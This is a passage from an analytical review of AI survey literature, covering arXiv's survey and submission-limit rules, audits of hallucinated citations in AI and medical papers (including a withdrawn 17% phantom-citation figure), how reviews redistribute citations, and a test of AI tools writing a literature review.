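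The rule affects some subjects more than others. Reviews and position papers make up nearly half of the papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category, compared with about 6% in Machine Learning. A defender can reply that the rule applies to a type of paper, not a subject. A study that interviews nurses about a diagnostic chatbot and an experiment on whether a model lies both report new results, so researchers can post either without peer review.

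That reply works less well for conceptual research on AI safety. A researcher might argue that a planned method of supervising AI systems would fail once the systems became more capable than their supervisors. If the argument comes with a formal model, a moderator will probably call it research. The same argument in plain prose looks like a position paper, which a journal or conference would have to accept before arXiv would. The decision depends heavily on a volunteer's quick judgement, and researchers doing unusual work have the most to lose from it.

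The rule also delays surveys. Lin and colleagues point out that peer review can take several months, by which time a survey's most important results may be out of date in a fast-moving field. They add that conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work, typically do not accept surveys. Alignment researchers face a further problem because the Alignment Journal generally asks for a preprint before it considers a paper, while arXiv now requires acceptance by a journal or conference before it posts a survey. Anyone who wants to submit a survey to the journal has to post the preprint somewhere else.

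The delay probably does little harm on crowded topics such as language model safety, because readers already have several recent surveys. It matters more when a subject is new and nobody has summarised it. But new subjects also attract the kind of rush that arXiv wants to stop, as the Model Context Protocol did.

Journals and conferences now do the filtering, and their checks can fail. Some journals publish almost anything for a fee, and 404 Media notes that language models have made this old problem much worse. The same report mentions peer reviewers who cut corners by using ChatGPT. Abalkina found that paper mills, which sell authorship of ready-made papers, had offered for sale many papers that were later submitted to conferences. A thin survey could therefore come back to arXiv with proof of acceptance and look more trustworthy than before.

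arXiv has some protection against this, because acceptance elsewhere does not oblige it to take a paper. But moderators who want to turn down a peer-reviewed survey must know which journals to distrust, and that puts back some of the work the rule was supposed to remove. Even a lax journal imposes a delay and often a fee, which should discourage people who produce surveys by the dozen. The rule probably reduces the number of thin surveys on arXiv more than it raises the quality of those that get through.

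### Who bears the cost of the monthly limit

Avasthi (2026), a preprint advocate who also opposed the survey rule, gives the most detailed criticism of the 2026 limit. Avasthi points out that if a small share of authors causes the strain, arXiv could restrict those authors instead of everyone. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. A paper mill can do the same. A student posting thesis chapters, or a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, may have more trouble. Because rejected submissions count toward the limit, a mistaken rejection can use up half of an author's allowance for that month.

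Avasthi would rather arXiv used AI to handle the volume of submissions. Authors would attach their data, code and a record of what their AI tools did, and papers that included these would go through quickly. Software would check whether the methods support the claims and whether the statistics can be recomputed. This is promising for experimental papers, where convincing data takes some effort to fake.

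It would work less well for surveys, which have no raw data of that kind. Survey authors could supply search queries, a list of excluded papers and notes on everything they read. But a language model can write plausible notes from a paper's abstract, so the notes would not prove that anyone had read the paper. It would be more useful to check that every reference exists and supports the sentence that cites it. This would catch false statements, but not a survey that merely lists accurate summaries.

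### Where refused surveys can go

Authors whose papers arXiv rejects can post them in many other places. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting the university's authors to deposit their computer science surveys and position papers there. Each deposited paper immediately gets a DOI, a permanent document identifier. SocArXiv accepts reviews and may suit work on AI and society. Authors can also use SSRN, Preprints.org, the general repository Zenodo or a personal website.

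It is unclear how many refused surveys end up in such places and how many their authors abandon. This matters for literature-review systems because a tool that searches the open web, or searches a catalogue of records from many repositories, may still find the refused surveys. A DOI makes this more likely, since it comes with a public record of the title and authors that catalogues can collect. A tool that searches only arXiv will find fewer new surveys because of the rule, although it will still find the thousands that arXiv posted earlier.

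For such a tool, the rule could make matters slightly worse, because a personal website lacks even the brief check that arXiv's moderators give each paper. But a survey on an obscure site probably attracts fewer readers and citations than one on arXiv, so a search tool that ranks by citations would place it lower. To find out which effect is larger, someone could take a sample of surveys that arXiv refused, find where their authors posted them, and put the same questions to several search tools. arXiv would have to take part, because it holds the list of refusals.

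### Dynamic Live Surveys

Lin and colleagues propose a different remedy called Dynamic Live Surveys. A research community would continually update one online survey per topic, instead of many authors each writing a survey that soon goes out of date.

Someone sets up a page for the topic, with its scope, main questions and founding papers. A language model then monitors preprint servers, conference proceedings and benchmark leaderboards. Within hours of a new paper appearing, it extracts the abstract, figures and main results, drafts a summary and updates a map of which papers cite which. Experts correct the drafts, compare methods in depth and revise the categories as the field changes. The system records who made each change and when. Contributors who disagree about how to divide up the subject can develop a rival version, and the community reviews it and votes on whether to merge it into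 the main one.

Suppose a live survey covered methods for detecting deception in language models. If a new paper reported that a detector failed on larger models, the system would add the result the same day. An expert might then notice that the experiment had also changed the type of deception, so size was not necessarily the cause, and add this to the comparison. Readers of an ordinary survey would have to wait for the next one and hope that its author noticed the same problem.

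The difficulty is finding enough expert time. If 200 relevant papers appeared each month and each took an expert ten minutes, the page would need about 33 hours of work a month, not counting time spent revising the categories or settling disputes. Lin and colleagues suggest rewarding contributors with digital badges, formal citations and co-authorship of archived snapshots, which the community might publish every three or six months. Co-authorship is probably the strongest of these incentives, since people write thin surveys partly to have one on their CV. But it could also encourage trivial edits, and someone would have to judge which contributions deserved credit.

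If the experts leave, the software will keep adding summaries, and the page will become a thin survey that looks current because its date is always recent. A single shared survey also concentrates errors. Ten separate surveys may repeat one another, but at least one might include a paper that the others missed. Branches could preserve some of that variety if people read them.

Lin and colleagues describe the idea as experimental and report no trial of it. In AI safety, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* already has a few of its features, including public comments where readers can report errors. But the review covers a single year, and no community updates it as papers appear. A modest trial could start from a list like Arb's, with a few paid editors each responsible for one research agenda. After a year, outside specialists could judge whether the result was more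 accurate than ordinary surveys of the same agendas, without knowing which was which. The trial could also compare how many hours each took.

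## An audit that reported 17% phantom citations in AI surveys

In January 2026, *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17.0% of 5,514 citations in 50 recent AI surveys were phantoms, meaning that no search could connect them to any digital object. The result suggested that many survey authors might have cited nonexistent sources, and arXiv can now ban an author for a year over a single such citation.

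The 17% figure was too high by a factor of more than a hundred. By the end of November, İlter had rechecked the same surveys, withdrawn the figure and retitled the paper. The revision, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), attributes most of the original result to the audit's own software. The first version is still worth examining because its abstract contained enough information to show that something was wrong.

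### How the software identified phantoms

İlter's software extracted the text of each survey from its PDF and put every citation through a series of checks:

1. If the citation had a DOI, the software looked it up. A working DOI made the citation valid, and a dead one sent it to the title search in step 5.
2. If it had an arXiv identifier, a working one made it valid. A dead one made it a phantom at once, with no title search.
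3. If it had a web address that worked, it was valid.
4. If the text was too garbled to use, the software labelled it "unknown".
5. Otherwise, the software searched for the title in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and Crossref, a registry of DOIs. It scored the closest match from 0 to 100%. A score of 85% or more meant valid, 50% to 85% meant "sloppy", and anything lower meant phantom.

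The last step uses fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two pieces of text are, so a real reference can still match despite a missing word or a typing error. But the extracted text must be roughly right. If the extraction software joins half of one reference to half of the next, even a famous paper may score below 50%. The audit counted such a failed search as evidence that the paper did not exist.

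The rules could also miss phantom citations. The check ended once an identifier worked, without comparing the title or authors, so an invented reference with another paper's arXiv identifier would pass.

İlter tested other cut-offs and got phantom rates between 14.2% and 21.3%. Raising only the cut-off for "valid", from 85% to 90%, increased the phantom rate from 17.0% to 19.8%. Under step 5 that should be impossible, because a citation that misses the higher cut-off becomes sloppy, not a phantom. The paper also gave a narrow 95% confidence interval of 16.0% to 18.0%, but this accounts only for sampling error and would not widen if the software misread thousands of references in the same way.

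### What the 939 phantoms were

The January abstract divided the phantoms into three groups. The counts below follow from its percentages.

| Reason for the failure | Citations | Share of phantoms | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in extracting the text | 737 | 78.5% | 13.4% |
| Dead identifier, valid title | 154 | 16.4% | 2.8% |
| No match found | 48 | 5.1% | 0.9% |

Only the 48 citations in the last group, 0.9% of the total, looked entirely invented. Including every citation with a dead identifier raises the share to 3.7%. The rest of the 17% came from problems reading PDFs, so anyone who worked this out in January had good reason to doubt the headline figure.

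The title also called the surveys "AI-assisted", but İlter had not tested whether their authors used AI. The audit had no comparison group of surveys from before language models, so even if the 17% rate was correct, it would not have shown that language models caused the phantom citations.

For the second audit, İlter collected 9,281 references from the papers' LaTeX source and no longer treated a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. When the software could not settle a case, İlter searched again, compared the authors and made the final decision by hand. None of the 939 references reported as phantoms was invented.

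İlter names four errors in the first version. The software's pattern for recognising DOIs also captured text that came after them. For instance, if "2023" follows a DOI, including those digits produces an address that leads nowhere. The software also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 surveys, so the 17% described only the other 34. Some statistics for individual papers could not be reproduced. Finally, the surveys spanned four and a half months, not the 16 months İlter had reported. The first version had found a nearly flat trend and concluded that bad citation practices had stabilised, but four and a half months is a short period on which to base that conclusion.

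The second audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Nine of the 13 were in surveys from which the first version had extracted nothing. İlter classes nine of the 13 as chimeric, meaning that they attach a real work's subject to invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the chimeric references carried the real work's arXiv identifier, so the January rules would have passed them. Automatic comparison of author names caught only two of the nine chimeric references.

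Eleven of the 13 fabricated references came from two surveys. The other two came from either one or two more surveys, so only three or four of the 50 surveys contained any. Another sample of 50 might easily have included no such surveys, or several more. The confidence interval seems to treat each reference as independent, and if so it understates this uncertainty.

### How the headline travelled

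Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, added a machine-written summary to its page for *The 17% Gap*. The summary attributes citation errors to language models and presents the steady rate of unresolved citations as a sign of "systemic issues". It omits the breakdown, which readers can find in the full abstract directly below. A literature-review system that stores only titles and short summaries would lack the information needed to question the 17% figure.

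Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reviewed the evidence on fabricated references and listed several measured rates, but not the 17% figure. The number of papers that have repeated the figure is unknown.

Someone who read the whole January abstract would have known not to rely on the 17% figure, but would still have come away with too high a rate. Discarding the extraction failures and dead identifiers leaves 0.9%, about six times the 0.14% found in the second audit. The lower rate appears only in the revision, which has the same arXiv identifier as the original. A later paper that cites this identifier could be citing it for 17% or for 0.14%, depending on when its author read it. A system that saved the January abstract will keep repeating a withdrawn result until it checks for a new version.

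### Do bad citations multiply?

İlter also worried that bad citations would build up as new surveys copied old ones. The first version modelled this on Muller's ratchet, an idea from genetics about harmful mutations accumulating in organisms that reproduce without mixing their genes. If errors arise at rate p in every generation of surveys, the share of good citations after t generations is

good share = (1 − p)^t

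If p is 17%, half of the citations would be bad after 3.7 generations. But the model assumes that each generation inherits all its citations from the one before and that nobody ever corrects an error. Under those assumptions, the share of good citations eventually approaches zero for any p above zero.

Real surveys add new references, so a more realistic model lets authors copy only a share c of them. İlter included this version in an appendix. Any citation may go wrong with probability p. A copied citation that escapes a new error is still bad if the original was bad, so

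next bad share = p + c(1 − p) × current bad share

The bad share stops changing when it reaches

settled bad share = p / (1 − c(1 − p))

With illustrative rates of 1% for new errors and 50% for copying, the overall error rate settles at about 2%. When new errors are rare, copying half of all references roughly doubles the error rate, and copying 90% multiplies it by about ten. If new errors arose at 0.14%, the rate in the second audit, even copying 90% of references would give an error rate of only 1.4%. Correcting some errors would lower these figures.

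İlter applied this version with p at 17% and half of the citations copied, and got a settled bad share of 29%. Even if the 17% had been right, this result would have been too high, because p should cover only new errors and the audit measured all the bad citations in the surveys, including any copied ones. If half of the citations were copied and the bad share had already settled at 17%, the rate of new errors would be about 9%.

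Nobody seems to have measured c. The overlap that Lin and colleagues found between reference lists does not give its value, because that overlap also includes papers that authors found independently.

### Comparing 2025 with the years before ChatGPT

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reported a much larger audit, of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, the social science server SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, is a co-author.

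Their software also fails to find some real works, so they measure what share of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and count only the later increase as hallucinated, without trying to decide which individual references are fake. If 3 references in 1,000 went unmatched in 2022 and 7 in 1,000 in 2025, they would attribute 4 in 1,000 to language models and treat the other 3 as ordinary errors. This method would probably have corrected most of the error in İlter's first audit, because İlter's software would have garbled PDFs from 2021 too, and subtracting those failures would have removed most of the 17%.

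The team first looked for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles. A second search left 1.54% unmatched, which the team looked for in Google Scholar. They then compared each month's unmatched rate with that of November 2022, after adjusting for changes in which journals and other venues authors cited.

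By August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The team estimates that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations during 2025. This total is approximate because the data stop in August and the team projected the remaining months from a growth curve. The August estimate is also uncertain, because almost two-thirds of it comes from PubMed Central, where the team analysed a random tenth of the papers.

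To test the method, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that the share the students judged nonexistent agreed with the estimate for all four collections. The design's main weakness is that the rate of ordinary matching errors may have changed since 2022. If authors now cite more work that is too new or obscure for the catalogues, the unmatched rate would rise without anyone inventing a reference. The hand check suggests that this is not the main explanation, although a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error.

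The method misses several kinds of phantom citation. Zhao and colleagues excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title. They matched on titles alone, so a reference with a real title and invented authors counts as real. They also excluded blog posts and technical reports, where much alignment research appears.

The audit can also miss phantom citations that spread. If at least three Google Scholar records mention a title, the team treats the work as real, even if nobody can find it. This keeps obscure books and old papers from being wrongly counted as phantoms, but a phantom that three authors have copied could also pass. The method is therefore weakest at detecting the copying that İlter's model describes. Such copying may be happening, since the team found a growing number of titles that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists. An author who searches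 for one of these titles may find it listed and take that as confirmation that the work exists.

### Which papers and authors are most affected

Most of the affected papers contain only a few phantom citations. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Many authors apparently accept a few of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. İlter's two bad surveys probably fit this pattern. Surveys in that sample average about 186 references, so five or six fabricated ones would be around 3% of the list.

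Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in computer science and the social sciences. Rates were also higher in arXiv subfields where more abstracts showed signs of machine writing, with a correlation of 0.44. Zhao and colleagues do not give a separate rate for surveys. The 0.14% in İlter's second audit is lower than arXiv's 0.39%, but that audit covered only 50 surveys and used a different method, so it does not show that surveys have a lower rate than other papers.

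Solo authors and small teams had higher rates of phantom citations than large teams. Last authors on affected arXiv papers, who in many fields are the senior researchers, had published about 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025 the gap had largely closed, so these researchers had sharply increased their output. Real researchers named in phantom citations tend to have published more than those named in comparable real citations. This may help phantoms go unnoticed, since a familiar name gives readers little reason to check the citation.

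arXiv's moderators stop some of these papers. Among 30,981 rejected submissions, the hallucination rate reached 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate among accepted papers. But the team estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent citations still got through. Journals did little better. When the team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. These were biology journals, but the result is a warning for arXiv's survey rule.

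### Machine learning conferences and medicine

Audits of leading conferences also find phantom citations, though the number depends heavily on the definition. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them, or about 1% of papers. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found that roughly one in twenty of that year's NeurIPS papers had at least two likely hallucinated references. Their count includes references with substantially wrong author lists, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, they found that usually fewer than 1% of references were affected.

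Manual audits also show how unreliable the first automated pass can be. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references as hallucinated, using a deliberately strict standard. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) manually verified every candidate from 17,842 language-processing papers. According to Tay, they found nearly 300 papers, or about 1.7%, with at least one hallucinated citation. Conferences that screen submissions automatically also get false alarms. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), ICLR 2026 reported this problem with its own checker.

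In medicine, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a nonexistent work, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Tay gives the total as 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million the team could check, but Retraction Watch printed the total as 4,406.

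Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers. Topaz's team probably found fewer mainly because it checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper is unlikely to have.

Topaz's team was particularly worried about review articles, where the fabrication rate was 57% higher than in other papers. Part of this difference may arise because reviews usually cite more works and so have more chances to include a fake. If the team counted fabrications per paper, as it did for its overall trend, the 57% could overstate how much more often individual references in reviews are fabricated.

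Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, known for its systematic medical reviews, called the findings serious but told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about its methods. The team had used AI to separate fabricated references from badly formatted ones and had validated this on 500 records. That concern about methods seems fair, given İlter's experience with automated checks.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that the audit treats all references alike, although a fake reference behind a paper's main conclusion does more harm than one in a passing remark. Topaz said that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fake references. Hosseini considers citations that AI gets partly wrong, or chooses in a biased way, a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. Zhao and colleagues likewise think that authors more often cite a real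 paper for a claim it does not make than cite an invented one, an error that can be caught only by reading the cited paper.

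## Whether surveys draw citations away from the papers they summarise

Authors who need support for a claim can cite either the paper that reported the result or a survey that mentions it. Citing the survey is quicker, and one reference can cover a whole topic. If many authors do this, the original papers may lose citations and become harder to find, because some search tools rank papers partly by citation count.

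### What happened after an expert review

The largest body of evidence comes from outside AI. *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021) examined about 5.9 million articles from 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016, mostly in the natural sciences and medicine. It counted as reviews only articles in Annual Reviews journals, where editors invite experts to summarise their fields. These reviews had cited about 509,000 of the 5.9 million articles.

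Most papers lose citations as they age, so a fall after a review is weak evidence that the review caused it. McMahan and McFarland therefore fitted a statistical model with a separate curve for the rise and fall of each article's citations, then looked for a break in the curve after a review cited the article. They adjusted for the journal's impact factor, the article's length and other factors, including how often the article was cited alongside papers that reviews had covered. They excluded citations from the reviews themselves. They used samples to keep the computation manageable. The main sample contained 144,097 articles, and repeat samples gave almost the same results.

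For a baseline article, they estimate that a first review reduces citations by about 11% in every later year, and that by the third review the loss is about 30%. The articles that reviews cited differed from this baseline in their journals, length and references, and their median loss was larger, at 38% per review, so an article that would have received ten citations a year would get about six. About 30% of the articles were expected to gain citations instead, though only around one in eight of those were expected to more than double them.

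An earlier study, *The kiss of death?* (Lachance, Poirier and Larivière, 2014), found no loss of citations. It took biomedical papers from 1990 that reviews first cited in 1992 or 1995, and measured the share of its lifetime citations that each paper received each year. It found no significant change after the review, whatever the paper's specialty.

McMahan and McFarland's result probably deserves more weight, because they used far more articles and adjusted for more of the differences between them. But reviewers may choose papers when their citations are at a sharp peak, and the natural drop afterwards could then look like an effect of the review. Authors may also be more willing to replace citations of the original papers with an invited expert's review than with a preprint by someone they have never heard of. And the data leave out conference proceedings, so they miss much of computer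 science.

### Which papers stay visible

If a review covers forty papers and discusses five in detail, a later author with room for three references may cite the review and two of those five. The other thirty-five then get no citation from this author, even though the review mentioned them.

McMahan and McFarland looked for this pattern by checking which papers authors cited together in the seven years before and after a review. They compared about 6,500 reviews with ordinary articles that had similar reference lists. Before a review, the papers in its reference list typically formed several tight groups with a few links between them. Afterwards, authors cited these papers less often alongside others in their group and more often alongside a few central papers. Papers that had linked the groups were the most likely to become central.

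These shifts were small. Even a paper in an ideal position, already central and a strong link between groups, became more central by only a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. Part of the change would have happened without a review. The groups appeared to loosen three times as much when McMahan and McFarland compared reviews with articles in general instead of with similar articles.

In *Does research being in a review article cannibalize your citations*, McMahan (2021) notes that a different review author might have picked different central papers, and that such choices could reinforce existing barriers related to gender or race. McMahan still finds it hard to imagine how researchers could make sense of a growing literature without reviews.

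A paper's loss of citations need not harm readers. If forty experiments support one careful conclusion, a reader may need only the review. It does harm readers when the review leaves out contrary results or important conditions and nobody goes back to the originals. Thin surveys make this more likely. They also give readers little help in choosing among the originals, so later authors might cite the survey alone, or whichever papers they had already heard of. The results for Annual Reviews cannot show which of these is more common.

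### References that authors copy

Authors can also cite an original paper without looking at it, by copying the reference from another paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, estimated how often this happens by tracing misprints. In one of their examples, a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had 4,301 citations by late 2002. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times, which is very unlikely to be coincidence.

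If 45 authors made these mistakes themselves, the other 151 probably copied them. Authors who copy a correct reference leave no such trace, but Simkin and Roychowdhury assume that they copy correct references just as often. The share of citing authors who consulted the original is then about 45/196, or 23%. A fuller version of the formula allows for people who introduce a new misprint while copying:

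share who consulted the original = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

Here D is the number of different misprints, T the total number of misprints and N the number of citations. This gives 22% for the 1973 paper. The estimates for twelve physics papers ranged from 11% to 58%, and Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of citations.

That figure is probably too high for science in general. All twelve papers were famous, and for a paper with only ten citations the same model gives about four readers. Some repeated misprints came from authors reusing their own reference lists, and allowing for this raises the 23% to 29%. Others were database errors, since 16 of 88 misprinted citations were correct in the articles themselves. A careful reader may also paste in a faulty reference from elsewhere, which modern reference software makes even easier. On the other hand, Simkin and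 Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* counts as a reader anyone who at least consulted a trusted source for the reference, which is much less than reading the paper.

The estimate gives a rough idea of c, the share of copied references in İlter's model of how bad citations build up. If survey writers copied 80% of their references and new errors arose at a rate of 0.14%, the error rate would settle at about 0.7%. This is only an illustration, because physicists citing famous papers may not resemble people who write AI surveys.

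Authors copy content as well as references. Simkin and Roychowdhury report that Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that quoted a passage by Ortega and also cited a work by Cole and Cole that had misquoted the passage in three places. Six of the seven repeated all three mistakes. A reader can correct a wrong page number by searching for the title, but has no sign that a quotation is distorted.

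### How four reviews helped to spread a medical claim

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) shows what can happen when authors rely on reviews for evidence. The study concerns inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and classified each of the 675 citations between them as supportive, neutral or critical.

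Ten of the papers contained the main experimental evidence. The four that supported the claim all came from one laboratory and received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments. The six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%, although no later paper rebutted their results. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

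Reviews played a large part in this. Greenberg traced chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of the chains, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. The reviews contained no new data on the claim, but they pointed readers towards the supportive experiments and away from the critical ones.

Some authors also misreported what a paper had found. One experiment detected no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Other papers presented as fact a suggestion that the protein appears before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this claim were to papers that did not address the order of events. Grant applications contained similar distortions, which researchers sometimes used to justify requests for funding.

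Greenberg studied only one claim and did most of the classification alone, though a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all the experimental ones. The number of citation chains also exaggerates how far the claim spread, because one new citation to a well-connected review can create hundreds of chains. Supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while chains grew 777-fold. The study is good evidence that researchers were more confident than the experiments justified, but it doesn't prove the claim false.

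Citation bias also occurs in other medical fields. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the citation network around surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Authors who favoured the operation often cited one another, but only two papers in the network cited an article that questioned it. In research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that authors were 1.5 times as likely to cite a paper that reported harm as one that did not. This bias is much weaker than the one Greenberg found, which suggests that the myositis case was extreme.

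Miscitation also occurs where nobody is defending a theory. *MyCites* reports a check of 306 citations in ecology, 7.2% of which gave no support to the claim they accompanied. A survey that repeats such a claim passes the mistake on to readers who may never see the original paper.

### What citation counts reveal about AI surveys

These studies all concern older literature. For AI, Elazar and Antoniak collected citation counts from OpenAlex but did not report whether machine-written papers received more or fewer citations than others.

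Any such comparison using their data would need care. They could find only 65.8% of their 2025 papers in OpenAlex, the lowest share of any year, and 2025 is also the year with the most machine-written papers. The share is low partly because OpenAlex indexes recent preprints incompletely, and partly because its records can lose their arXiv DOI once a journal or conference publishes the paper, so a search by that DOI may miss some of the most successful papers. Seniority could also affect the comparison. Pangram flagged 11% of papers by junior authors and 7% of those by senior ones. Well-known researchers tend to attract citations whatever they write, so machine-written papers could have fewer citations because their authors are less well known.

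Raw citation counts for prominent surveys are not much help. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) surveys the whole field, and the website Awesome LLM Papers lists 60 citations for it without dating the count. Ji posted the first version on 30 October 2023, so the survey gained about 60 citations a year if the count dates from October 2024, but only about 20 a year if it dates from October 2026. Another database could give a very different total, because databases differ in which preprints, theses and conference papers they cover.

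A fair comparison between the survey and the papers it covers would take every citation count from one database on the same day and adjust for each paper's age. Suppose an experiment from late 2017 had 900 citations in late 2026 and a survey from late 2023 had 300. Both would average 100 a year. These averages would not show whether authors cited the survey instead of the experiment. Testing that would require checking whether citations to the experiment fell after the survey appeared, compared with citations to a similar experiment that the survey left out.

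### Could thin surveys lift one another?

Lin and colleagues describe a process they call "literature poisoning", in which machine-written surveys would first gain citations because they are easy to find, and then gain more by citing one another. The name is an analogy with data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model.

McMahan and McFarland's data, which offer a partial test, show that a review in a reference list tended to become more central over the next seven years than the other papers on the list. The gain was no larger when the list belonged to another review. Reviews therefore seem to attract attention as a field develops, with no sign that being cited by another review adds to this. These were expert reviews, though, and thin surveys could behave differently.

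Simkin and Roychowdhury show how a lead in citations can grow without any difference in quality. In their model, an author picks five papers at random, cites them and copies each of their references with 14% probability. A paper with many citations appears in more reference lists, so authors are more likely to copy it. The model predicts about 44 papers with at least 500 citations among the 18,500 or so that appeared in *Physical Review D* between 1975 and 1994, and the actual number was 44. If authors had chosen every reference at random, there would almost certainly have been none. The match does not prove that quality is irrelevant, since Simkin and Roychowdhury chose the model's settings to fit the data, and authors who preferred good papers might produce a similar pattern.

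To draw citations away from the papers they summarise, thin surveys would first need more citations than those papers. If ten surveys appeared one after another and each cited all the earlier ones, they would exchange 45 citations, of which the first would receive nine and the last none. This would hardly matter on a topic whose main papers have thousands of citations, but on a new topic where the best experiment has only eight, the first survey would rank above it. The conjecture is therefore most plausible for new and narrow subjects, such as the Model Context Protocol when its surveys appeared.

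Citations between surveys are not in themselves a bad sign, because authors need to cite earlier surveys to explain how a new one differs. Evidence of poisoning would have to show that these citations lead other authors to cite thin surveys more often, and better papers on the same topic less often.

### Bought citations and citations from preprints

Some citations exist only because someone arranged them. A seller who controls a supply of papers can add a customer's work to those papers' reference lists. Surveys are convenient for this because they normally cite many loosely related works, and five more references would not stand out among nearly 200.

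Authors can also raise their own citation counts by posting preprints that cite each other. Ten preprints that each cite the other nine create 90 citations, provided the author revises the early ones to cite the later ones. Under arXiv's monthly limit, one person would need five months to post all ten, but co-authors could share the work or use other servers. The 90 citations would appear only in databases that count citations from preprints.

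Preprints written in good faith also inflate citation counts. Submissions to arXiv have roughly doubled in two years, so if the average paper cites as many works as before, there are now about twice as many new citations each month. A recent survey can therefore collect more citations in its first months than an older one did, without being more useful. A database that lists a preprint and its journal version separately may also count their references twice.

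Excluding self-citations doesn't remove bought citations, because those come from other people. Counting citing research groups instead of citing papers would help, as would checking whether each citing paper is on a related subject. Even so, an honest author may later copy a bought reference, and the new citation will look genuine. Each new misprint in citations to the 1973 physics paper was copied more than three times on average.

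### A study that could measure the uptake of thin surveys

None of these studies measured how often authors cite thin surveys of AI safety. A study that did might start with 200 AI safety surveys posted on arXiv in 2024, before the restriction changed which surveys appeared there. Specialists would rate how well each survey compares and explains the work it covers, without seeing its authors' names, its citation count or the result of any AI detector. Some specialists would recognise well-known surveys anyway, so they should say when they do.

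The team would then pair each thin survey with a good one on the same topic, posted within about three months of it by similarly senior authors. It would compare each pair's citation counts two years after posting, using a single database and excluding self-citations. Medians would be safer than averages because one famous survey could outweigh all the others.

The most useful step would be to read the passages that cite the surveys. Listing several surveys on jailbreaks does no harm, even if some are thin. Citing only a survey for the claim that a training method reduces deception is more worrying. The team would check whether the original experiment supports the claim and whether the paper cites that experiment elsewhere. A thin survey with twenty citations of this kind could do more damage than one with a hundred passing mentions.

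Reading 20 citing passages for each survey would mean reading 4,000 in total. At five minutes each, that would take about 330 hours, not including the time needed to look up the original experiments.

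## What language models cite when they review a literature

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested three AI tools on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that can accompany severe storms in western Europe. The team already knew the literature on this subject well. For an earlier review, Schultz and others had collected 102 articles that use the term, published between 1968 and 2023. They judged 18 substantial, because the plume was the article's subject or integral to its argument. The other 84 mentioned it only in passing.

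The tools were Claude Code and Codex, which are agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that run on the user's computer, and Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads. Each received all 102 articles and the same instructions to write a critical synthesis on ten themes without searching the web. Two storm researchers then scored every theme from 1 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and insight, without knowing which tool had written what. Reviewer A had led the earlier human review, in which Reviewer B took no part.

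| Tool | Articles cited | Substantial articles covered | Substantial share of citations | Reviewer A's mean score | Reviewer B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79 | 18 of 18 (100%) | 23% | 4.32 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 41 | 16 of 18 (89%) | 39% | 3.68 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 27 | 13 of 18 (72%) | 48% | 3.34 | 2.92 |

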